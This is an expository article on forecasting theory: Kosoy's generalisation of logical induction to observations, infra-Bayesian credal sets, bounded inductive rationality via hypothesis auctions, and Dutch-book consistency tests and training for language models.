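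A stricter Skeptic bets separately near each price level, which makes the forecasts well calibrated. Vovk and colleagues tried such a forecaster on 1,000 random bits, and its forecasts nearly matched those from a simple running proportion. They then added 1,000 zeros followed by 1,000 ones. The forecasts fell fairly quickly during the zeros, but as they rose again they stayed near 50 per cent for a while.

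These forecasts also take little computation. According to Perdomo and Recht, a forecaster who has to pass *d* tests of this general kind needs time roughly proportional to *d* for each forecast, and the average error shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by √*T*. Nobody has proved a comparable speed for Ann's market.

*Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) traces the basic idea to Levin. Takemura's 2004 lemma, reproduced in *Predictions as statements and decisions*, extends it from a single bit to a distribution over a much wider range of outcomes. Kosoy's forecaster goes further, betting on the whole infinite future every day.

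### Gamblers for every model

Each day, Ann now announces a probability distribution over all the infinite sequences that agree with what she has seen. Kosoy calls the traders *gamblers*. A gambler's bet pays an amount β(*x*) if the full sequence turns out to be *x*, and it costs whatever Ann expects it to pay. The gambler's gain is therefore

β(*x*) − E[β],

where E[β] is the average of β under Ann's forecast. If the bet pays a dollar when the next two bits match, and Ann gives this a 60 per cent chance, the gambler gains 40 cents on a match and loses 60 cents otherwise. The bet is fair according to Ann, but if the copying rule holds, the gambler gains 40 cents on every pair.

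Kosoy gives each model on the list its own gamblers, who profit on average if the model is true. Suppose Ann forecasts the sensor's three readings at 5, 35 and 60 per cent. Every distribution in the model gives the first reading a chance of at least 10 per cent. A gambler who buys a share in that reading for 5 cents therefore gains at least 5 cents on average, without knowing which distribution is true.

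By the Hahn–Banach theorem, such a bet exists whenever Ann's forecast is some distance outside a convex model. If the model is not convex, there may be no such bet. For example, if the chance of heads is either one third or two thirds and Ann's price is 50 cents, buying heads loses money on average in the first case and selling heads loses money on average in the second.

Luck affects these bets, unlike bets on shares that paid on proofs. A gambler who each round buys one 5-cent share in a reading with a 10 per cent chance is $5 ahead on average after 100 rounds, with a standard deviation of $3, so she could still be behind. After 10,000 rounds she is $500 ahead on average, with a standard deviation of only $30. Kosoy's gamblers bet only when their expected gain is at least a fixed fraction of the amount at risk, and they wait until their earlier bets are nearly settled. With probability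 1, such a gambler's losses stay bounded, and if her total stakes grow without limit, so do her gains.

Ann adds up all the gamblers' bets and chooses as her forecast a distribution that puts all its probability on the sequences where the combined bet pays the most. A generalisation of Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such a distribution exists. The price of the combined bet then equals the most it can pay, so the gamblers as a group can't gain on any sequence.

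As in the original market, Kosoy limits each gambler's losses so that nobody can profit at another's expense forever. The copy of gambler number *k* with a budget of *b* dollars trades at 1/(*k*²*b*³) of full size. All the copies together can lose at most about $2.71, so each gambler's winnings are also limited. If the hundredth gambler never falls $1 behind, her limit is about $27,000. In Ann's original market, the corresponding limit was more than 10³⁰ dollars, because the weights there shrink much faster.

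A forecaster *dominates* a gambler if the gambler can't exploit the forecasts. Ann dominates every gambler on the list. The gamblers for a true model would gain without limit if they kept making large bets, so their bets must shrink towards zero. The bets shrink only as Ann's forecast gets closer to the model, so her forecast must approach it.

### What the forecasts converge to

Let Fₙ be Ann's forecast after *n* observations. Let Mₙ be the set of forecasts that model M allows at that point, which is roughly what remains after conditioning each of its distributions on the observations. Kosoy's main theorem is that, for any countable list of models, there is a forecaster such that

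dₙ(Fₙ, Mₙ) → 0 as *n* → ∞

with probability 1, for every model M on the list that contains the true distribution. Here dₙ is the distance from the forecast to the set. If the true distribution belongs to several models, the forecast approaches all of them.

For the copying rule, the theorem implies that the probability Ann gives to a match approaches 100 per cent, both for the next pair and for the pair a hundred places later. It implies nothing about the even-numbered bits.

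The distance between two forecasts is the largest difference in what they expect a bet to pay, counting only bets of limited size whose payment changes gradually with the sequence. Kosoy has to rescale this distance as the days pass, because otherwise any two forecasts would come to look close as the past they agree on grew longer. The scale in effect determines how far ahead the forecasts have to be reliable, and a different scale may require a different forecaster.

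Bayesians have a stronger theorem for complete hypotheses. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that if a Bayesian gives the true distribution any positive initial probability, her forecasts converge to the true ones in *total variation*, meaning that her largest error in the probability of any event approaches zero, even for events that depend on the entire future. Under the copying rule, her probability that all future pairs will match would approach 100 per cent.

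Kosoy's theorem doesn't guarantee this. Suppose that on day *n* Ann gives each future pair a chance of 1 − 1/*n* of matching, independently of the others. Her forecasts for individual pairs approach certainty as *n* grows, which is enough for the theorem. But every day she gives zero chance to all future pairs matching. The theorem's conclusion is weaker, but it only requires Ann's list to include a model that contains the true distribution, rather than the distribution itself.

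### What changes from the logical inductor

Kosoy (2017) had already argued in *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction* that the principles of logical induction apply far beyond logic. Several parts of the original market change when it forecasts observations.

| | Logical inductor | Kosoy's forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the bets | Sentences | An infinite sequence of observations |
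| Source of facts | A computable list of proofs | Observations, which may be random |
| Daily prices | A finite list, not always coherent | A full probability distribution |
| Opponents | All polynomial-time traders | Any countable list of gamblers |
| Learning | Certain | With probability 1 |
| Computing cost | Finite but enormous | Left out |

Ann's forecasts now exactly obey the laws of probability every day, which her original prices could not do. But Kosoy proves only that suitable forecasts exist and provides no program that computes them. The theorem also gives no rate at which the forecasts improve.

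### A hard calculation inside the world

Suppose the machine from the previous section repeats its routine forever, each time with a new coin toss and a more distant digit of π. It shows the toss, then 1 for an odd digit or 0 for an even one, then the XOR of the two bits. "Every third bit is the XOR of the two before it" is a partial model that contains the true distribution, however hard the digits are to calculate. Once Ann has learned this rule and seen the first two bits of a round, she can predict the third with near certainty.

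No hypothesis on her list has to compute the digits. When MIRI announced the paper in 2018, it emphasised this advantage over classical Bayesian inference, since a reasoner can then make predictions about a world at least as complex as itself.

But the theorem doesn't determine the probability Ann should give an odd digit before it appears. Her original market would settle near 50 cents if no efficient program could find a pattern in the digits. The theorem covers only models that contain the true distribution. The digits of π are fixed, so the true distribution gives each one either a 0 or a 100 per cent chance of being odd. The theorem therefore wouldn't cover the model "each digit has a 50 per cent chance of being odd" if Ann added it to her list.

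Ann could instead add the correct rule for the digits. She would then learn to predict them, but only because one of the gamblers betting against her would know every digit in advance, which is possible because their computing time is unlimited. So the theorem helps with the easier patterns around the calculation, but not with logical uncertainty about the calculation itself.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, a forum post, argues that reasoners need partial models because they can't hold an exact hypothesis about anything more complex than themselves. A commenter objected that learning doesn't always require running the hypotheses. Suppose a learner is trying to identify which of two functions it has been given. One returns the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other, and the other returns the size of the largest group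 with no connections between them. Both are hard to compute in general, but the learner can tell them apart by asking about ten points that are all connected to each other, since the answer will be 10 for the first function and 1 for the second.

The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that nobody could write down a learnable list containing an exact description of the universe. The example also concerns identifying a function, which is easier than forecasting. Even after identifying the function, the learner still can't predict its value for a large network.

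### Keeping the whole set

*Infra-Bayesianism* grew out of incomplete models. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor and Kosoy, traces it to Kosoy's earlier posts. The reasoner keeps a convex set of distributions, called a *credal set*, instead of using a market to produce a single forecast. It judges each option by its worst average result over the set. In the full theory, each distribution also has an added constant, according to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026).

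*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the rule with a bet. Bob gives "yes" a 50 per cent chance on each of two yes-or-no questions. Omega, who is very good at predicting both the answers and Bob, chooses which question to ask. Bob may decline to bet, but if he bets he wins $1.10 for a right answer and loses $1 for a wrong one. Betting loses him 47.5 cents on average, because he has only a 25 per cent chance of being right about both questions, and otherwise Omega asks one that he gets wrong. The bet looks good to him if he assumes that his answer has no influence on the true one.

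Ingrid's credal set includes every way Omega might choose the question. Whatever answers she plans to give, she loses on average under some member of the set, so she declines. Bob could also avoid losing by giving up his assumption about cause and effect, but the post describes the alternative as an odd view of the world.

If hypotheses are sets, forecasts can be sets too. Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, gives the example of predicting a car's motion from the laws of physics without assuming anything about the driver. A forecast is a set of possible next positions. It counts as correct if it includes the actual position and no position that the true hypothesis rules out. It doesn't have to include every position the true hypothesis allows, because if the driver never floors the accelerator, nobody can learn how fast the car can go.

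For any list of hypotheses, the number of mistakes over *N* rounds either stays below a fixed limit, grows roughly as √*N*, or grows in proportion to *N*. Even when the limit is fixed, it can be much higher for open-ended hypotheses than for ordinary ones. Suppose there are 1,024 situations, and the label is always 1 in one of them but may be 0 or 1 in all the others. A learner who has to find the special situation may make 1,023 mistakes, because when she wrongly allows both labels there, the label she then sees doesn't reveal the mistake. With 1,024 ordinary hypotheses, she never needs to make more than ten.

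Other recent papers address how much computation prediction takes, which the 2017 theorem left out. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) gives a polynomial-time method for sequences that a small number of equations can describe completely. Each equation either fixes one symbol or requires two regularly spaced parts of the sequence to be equal. The copying rule is an equation of the second kind. But if the even-numbered bits follow no pattern, describing the whole sequence takes a separate equation for each of them. The bound on mistakes then exceeds the length of the sequence, so it doesn't guarantee that the method will learn even the copying rule.

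Kosoy and Pathak (2026) keep the hypotheses incomplete in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations relating the action to the average outcome. The learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees an outcome, while an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows. They give a polynomial-time learner whose total shortfall from the best result that someone who knew the hypothesis could guarantee grows only about as fast as √*T* over *T* rounds. They also show that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so an efficient method for incomplete models in general is unlikely.

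## Limited bettors in decisions and in language-model training

So far Ann has only had to name prices. When she also has to choose between options, good prices are not enough, because she never finds out what the options she turned down would have paid.

### Prices for options that nobody takes

Suppose a machine lets Ann take either 50 cents or a dollar every day. For each option, she uses conditional prices to work out how much she expects to receive if she takes it, then picks the option with the higher figure. A trader with most of the market's money could hold the figure for the 50 cents at 50 cents and the figure for the dollar at zero, so that Ann takes the 50 cents every day. The trader's bets on the 50 cents are accurate, and its bets on the dollar are called off because Ann never takes it. The trader loses nothing and can do the same the next day, so Ann's prices can meet the logical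 induction criterion while she gives up 50 cents a day.

Ann could occasionally pick an option at random, and anyone who underpriced the dollar would then lose money. But an option may pay differently when she takes it at random, for instance if others reward her for being predictable. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, don't want a theory of rational choice to require randomness. They also object to the usual standard for repeated choices, minimising *regret*, the difference between what Ann receives and what the best option would have paid.

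In the example, the payoffs depend on how likely Ann is to pick option 1. Option 1 pays 25 cents plus 50 cents times that probability. Option 2 pays as much as option 1, plus 25 cents times that probability.

| Ann always picks | Option 1 pays | Option 2 pays | Ann receives | Her regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | $0.75 | $1.00 | $0.75 | $0.25 |
| Option 2 | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0 |

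Minimising regret would cost her 50 cents a round. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore judge Ann only by the rewards she actually receives.

### Promises and tests

In each round, Ann picks one option from a finite list, announces an estimate of her reward, and receives between $0 and $1. A *hypothesis* is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward. Ann *rejects* a hypothesis in any round where it promises more than her estimate, and she *tests* it by taking the option it recommends. Its *record* is the sum of the reward minus the promise over all its tests.

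Ann is a *boundedly rational inductive agent* for a list of hypotheses if she meets two conditions:

- In the long run, her estimates are no higher than her rewards on average.
- If she rejects a hypothesis in infinitely many rounds, its record in those rounds falls without limit.

A single test can lower a record by at most a dollar, so Ann can keep rejecting a hypothesis only if it keeps failing tests. She may test it more and more rarely, but she can't stop testing it permanently after a hundred bad results. The paper roughly summarizes this as testing every hypothesis infinitely often, although a hypothesis that never promises more than she already expects needs no test.

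These conditions resolve the case of the machine that offers 50 cents or a dollar. The hypothesis "take the dollar" promises a dollar, and Ann receives a dollar every time she tests it. Its record therefore stays at zero, so she can reject it only finitely many times. After that, her estimate must be a dollar, and the first condition requires her to earn it.

### A repeated bet on π

In round *t*, Ann chooses between a sure amount and a ticket that pays a dollar if the binary digit of π at position 2ᵗ is 1. The sure amount alternates between 30 and 60 cents. Suppose that half of these digits are 1s and that no program with her computing time can predict them better than chance.

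The first condition alone hardly restricts her. She could always take the ticket and alternate between estimates of nothing and a dollar. The second condition brings in hypotheses such as these:

| Recommendation | Promise | Average result of a test | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure amount | That amount | Exactly as promised | Ann's estimate must eventually be at least the sure amount |
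| Take the ticket | 49 cents | 1 cent better | Her estimate must eventually be at least 49 cents |
| Take the ticket | 70 cents | 20 cents worse | She may keep rejecting it but must keep testing it |

The second line also works for promises of 49.9 cents, 49.99 cents and so on, so Ann's estimate must approach at least 50 cents when the sure amount is 30, and be at least 60 cents when it is 60. These minimums average 55 cents a round, which she has to earn. Always taking the sure amount would earn her 45 cents on average, and always taking the ticket would earn her 50. She can reach 55 only by taking the ticket when the sure amount is 30 cents and refusing it when the sure amount is 60, in all but a vanishing share of rounds. So she bets as if each digit had an even chance, although she never states a probability for one.

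The conditions also help with an offer that defeats a logically omniscient reasoner. Option 1 pays a sure 50 cents. Option 2 pays a dollar if the reasoner's own program picks option 1, and otherwise nothing. If she knows she will pick option 1, option 2 is worth a dollar, so she should pick that instead. But if she knows she will pick option 2, it is worth nothing, so she should pick option 1. Ann avoids this contradiction because she learns only from the payoffs she receives. Option 2 pays nothing whenever she takes it, so she learns to take the 50 cents.

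### An auction among hypotheses

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a program can meet both conditions for any list of computable hypotheses that another program can write out. Their method is an auction in which each hypothesis has some money and bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The highest bidder pays its bid, Ann takes the option it recommends, and the bidder receives the reward. Ann's estimate is the winning bid.

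Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance. In one schedule from the paper, hypothesis *i* gets 1/(*n* × *i*²) of a dollar in round *n*. Each hypothesis receives an unlimited amount over time, but the average paid out per round shrinks to zero. Bidders can overpay only with money from the allowances, so Ann's estimates can't stay too high on average. If she keeps rejecting a hypothesis, it must be too poor to bid what it promises, which means it has lost an unlimited amount in tests, since its allowances add up without limit.

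This takes far less computation than finding prices for a logical inductor, because Ann only has to run the hypotheses and find the highest bid. But she needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses have. Otherwise, a hypothesis could simulate her, recommend an option she was not going to take and promise a dollar. She would keep rejecting the hypothesis without testing it.

The theorem doesn't limit how long it takes for good advice to be followed, and the delay may be very long. Suppose hypothesis 1 reliably earns 50 cents a round and hypothesis 100 would earn 80. With the allowances above, hypothesis 100 needs more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ rounds to save the 50 cents it must bid. If the allowances shrink like 1/√*n* instead of 1/*n*, it needs only about six million rounds. But Ann's estimates over the first thousand rounds could then be too high by up to 10 cents on average, instead of about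 1 cent.

The agent, Ann, estimates only her own rewards, and nothing makes those estimates obey the laws of probability, whereas a logical inductor's prices obey them in the limit. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their conditions could make Ann's estimates obey them too.

### What two such agents can learn to do

Suppose Ben and Clara play the same game every round, and each can cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 60 cents each. If both defect, they get 20 cents each. If only one defects, the defector gets 80 cents and the other gets nothing. Each player gets 20 cents more by defecting, whatever the other does, and a player who defects always gets at least 20 cents.

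Game theorists call results that allow a wide range of outcomes in such games *folk theorems*. Oesterheld and colleagues prove one for their agents. For any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than each can guarantee, there are two boundedly rational inductive agents whose long-run play comes arbitrarily close to that pattern. Conversely, any such agent earns at least its guaranteed amount in the long run, as long as its list includes the simplest hypotheses.

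For example, Ben and Clara might cooperate in 95 per cent of rounds and each estimate a reward of 50 cents. If a hypothesis recommends that Ben defect and promises 80 cents, he has to test it. But he tests it only in certain rare rounds, in which Clara also defects, so he receives 20 cents. That is 60 cents less than promised, so the hypothesis's record drops by 60 cents and Ben can keep rejecting its advice.

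Cooperation here depends on Ben's tests falling in the rounds when Clara defects. The proof arranges this by letting the two players randomise jointly. The theorem doesn't predict what two separately built agents would do, and it also allows Ben and Clara to take turns exploiting each other for an average of 40 cents each. Still, these agents can cooperate, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues point out that agents who minimise regret necessarily end up defecting. In the older folk theorems for repeated games, players cooperate for the sake of later rewards, but here each agent considers only the current round.

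That restriction rules out planning. The forum post *The Hyena problem in long-term planning* credits the auction with solving the problem of untaken options, but adds that the theory covers only one-step decisions. Some learning systems already use auctions for longer tasks, and Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2025), in *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond*, connect these systems with logical induction and bounded inductive rationality. In one design, bidders buy the right to act from its previous owner. If Ben's move earns nothing but lets Clara earn a dollar on the next move, she may pay him 90 cents for the right to make it. Their paper is a research proposal and doesn't extend the guarantees of Oesterheld and colleagues to this design.

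### Sure profits against language models

People increasingly ask language models, which are programs that have learned to continue text, for probabilities. In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) proposes testing a model by calculating the largest profit, per dollar of total stake, that a bettor could guarantee against its stated probabilities. The calculation requires only the probabilities and the logical relations between the claims, not knowledge of which claims are true. Andrews also suggests using this profit as a penalty in training, and notes that logical induction relies on a related principle.

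This test differs from the logical induction criterion, which concerns unlimited winnings over infinitely many days. Whether the sure profit on a finite list of claims is 15 cents or zero, it can't show whether a model meets the criterion, because good or bad prices could follow any finite record. Repeated wins do count against a model whose weights never change. If one simple kind of bet wins on every new batch of claims, it will probably keep winning, whereas a logical inductor would have to adapt. Experiments can also measure things the theorems don't cover, such as how large the errors are after a given amount of training.

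A trader in Ann's market can profit by working out a fact before its proof arrives, but Andrews's bettor knows only how the claims are related. A model could therefore deny every truth about geography and still pass, as long as its answers were consistent with each other.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) ran the test on fifteen models, including Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. They showed each model 60 days of a stock's returns and asked separately for the probability of each of 14 claims about the next day. In one set of answers, the probabilities were 40.00 per cent for a small fall, 38.33 per cent for a small rise and 81.67 per cent for "one or the other". A bettor who buys a third of a share in each of the first two claims and sells a third of a share in the last gains 1.1 cents whatever the stock does.

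The average sure profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' accuracy varied much less, but the more consistent models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

Even GPT-OSS-120B became less consistent when the request included an irrelevant remark, such as that the user's phone battery was at 70 per cent. Averaging its answers over five attempts helped little, because 95 per cent of them were the same every time. Asking about all 14 claims in one message removed nearly all the inconsistency, which suggests that it arises mainly between answers given in separate conversations.

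### Training against a limited bettor

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) uses this kind of test to define understanding. A model understands a set of words to a certain degree if no bettor who combines at most *k* related claims can guarantee more than a chosen small profit. A two-claim bettor can use a claim and its negation, or the same claim in two question formats. A three-claim bettor can also use "A is higher than B", "B is higher than C" and "A is higher than C". The definition limits the number of claims in a bet rather than the bettor's computing time. For any fixed *k*, a program can check all the bets in polynomial time, which avoids the worst-case difficulty of checking for complete consistency.

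"Understanding" seems too strong a word for this, since a model that gave every such claim a 50 per cent chance would pass. Dragonevskiy accepts that consistency is not enough for knowledge.

The paper also argues that ordinary training produces inconsistency. Suppose half the texts a model learns from assert a claim, half deny it, and the writers who assert it tend to be more formal. A model that predicts these texts perfectly might give the claim 60 per cent in a formal context and 40 per cent in an informal one. A bettor can then buy at 40 cents and sell at 60, gaining 20 cents on each share, and training on more data of the same kind won't close the gap. One could object that style is evidence about the author, but Dragonevskiy replies that a user's choice of how to phrase a question carries no evidence about the claim.

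Before measuring four small models, three from the Qwen2.5 family and SmolLM3-3B, Dragonevskiy decided to end the project if the median sure profit was below 5 cents per dollar for all of them. The highest median was 2.4 cents. Dragonevskiy then reexamined the data and found that betting on the same claim in Russian and English earned between 2 and 15 cents on average. The training experiments are based on this pattern, which was found only after the planned test had failed, though Dragonevskiy wrote down new pass criteria before each of the main experiments.

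The first experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, on true and false statements of fact. Half the runs also had a penalty equal to the profit of the best two-claim bettor. With the penalty, the median profit from betting on a claim and its negation fell from 33 cents to 0.3 cents. But in two of the four penalised runs, the model became consistent while its probabilities no longer reflected which statements were true. It could avoid the penalty by giving every claim 50 per cent, or by giving extreme probabilities that agreed with each other but not with the facts.

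The next experiment added an *anchor*, a penalty for squared error on claims whose truth Dragonevskiy knew. A later experiment used the anchor without the bettor. The profits below are in cents per dollar, on claims the model had not seen in training.

| | Untrained | Facts only | Facts and anchor | Facts, anchor and bettor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and negation, median | 23.7 | 28.2 | 11.8 | 0.15 |
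| Same claim in two formats, average | 9.7 | 11.6 | 13.7 | 4.1 |
| New facts answered correctly | 55% | 83% | – | 85% |

The anchor accounts for part of the improvement on negations but none of the improvement across formats. With both the anchor and the bettor, eight of the ten runs stayed stable, the number Dragonevskiy had required.

Dragonevskiy also replaced the exact bettor with a small network that had to learn which bets were profitable. It chose among four genuine bets and four decoys that could never guarantee a profit, and learned to put 75 per cent of its money on the genuine ones, up from about half. Training the model against this network reduced the sure profits about as much as training against the exact bettor. But the model's accuracy on questions that required a chain of comparisons was 74 per cent, compared with 91 per cent after training against the exact bettor.

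The method was less reliable on a model with 7 billion parameters. One of four runs collapsed to 51 per cent accuracy on facts, and another narrowly missed the standard for stability. Four further runs with different settings had neither problem, which is encouraging, but they are too few to be conclusive. Low sure profits are also harder to interpret at this size, because even before training the larger model gave nearly every claim a probability close to 0 or 100 per cent, so some of its apparent consistency was overconfidence.

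### Whether the gains carry over

Training against two-claim bettors seems to have helped with some related inferences but not all of them. It helped with three-claim bets on chains of comparisons, although Dragonevskiy had expected it not to help with bets of that size. The average sure profit on these chains was 0.15 cents, compared with 0.36 for the untrained model and 2.0 for the model trained only on facts. In the first experiment, bets on "A and B" showed no change beyond noise.

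A test on another model, Phi-3.5-mini, used a new Russian phrase for "it is false that". Betting on negations with this phrase earned 0.5 cents against the model trained with the bettor and 12.6 cents against the control. With the familiar phrase, betting against the trained model earned almost nothing, so the effect of the training depended slightly on the wording. All these claims came from a few sentence templates, and nobody has tested the trained models on ordinary text.

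*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier, less successful attempt. The team devised ten consistency checks for forecasts of real events. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed 58 per cent of the negation checks on questions from forecasting websites, with errors at least as bad as giving 50 and 60 per cent to opposite outcomes. The team then generated related questions and adjusted another model's forecasts until a bettor could no longer profit from them. This made the forecasts more consistent on the check used for the adjustment, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their results on the other checks. The team changed only the model's outputs, whereas Dragonevskiy changed a model's weights, which may partly explain why the earlier attempt was less successful.

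Adjusting forecasts to make them consistent can make the one that matters less accurate. Suppose Ann gives 90 per cent to a claim that turns out to be true and 30 per cent to its negation. The nearest consistent pair is 80 and 20. Dragonevskiy proves that such an adjustment reduces the total squared error whatever the truth is, and here it falls from 0.10 to 0.08. But the squared error on the claim itself rises from 0.01 to 0.04.

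In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.1, with access to news searches, to forecast each question along with several related ones, such as its opposite. A smaller model, which they had trained partly on the outcomes of past questions, then read all the probabilities and the reasoning behind them and revised the forecasts. On 1,587 new questions, this reduced several measures of inconsistency by 82 to 90 per cent and the average squared error by 9.3 per cent.

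| Method | Change in squared error |
|---|---|
| Trained reviser | –9.3% |
| Average of ten forecasts of the same question | –6.6% |
| Nearest consistent forecasts | –2.8% |
| Trained reviser without the reasoning | –2.7% |
| Language model asked to reconcile the forecasts, without training | +4.0% |

The trained reviser left some inconsistency, but it was more accurate than the nearest consistent forecasts and the untrained model's revisions, both of which were perfectly consistent. Most of its advantage disappeared when Yuan and colleagues withheld the reasoning, so the advantage seems to have come more from the evidence behind the forecasts than from consistency itself.
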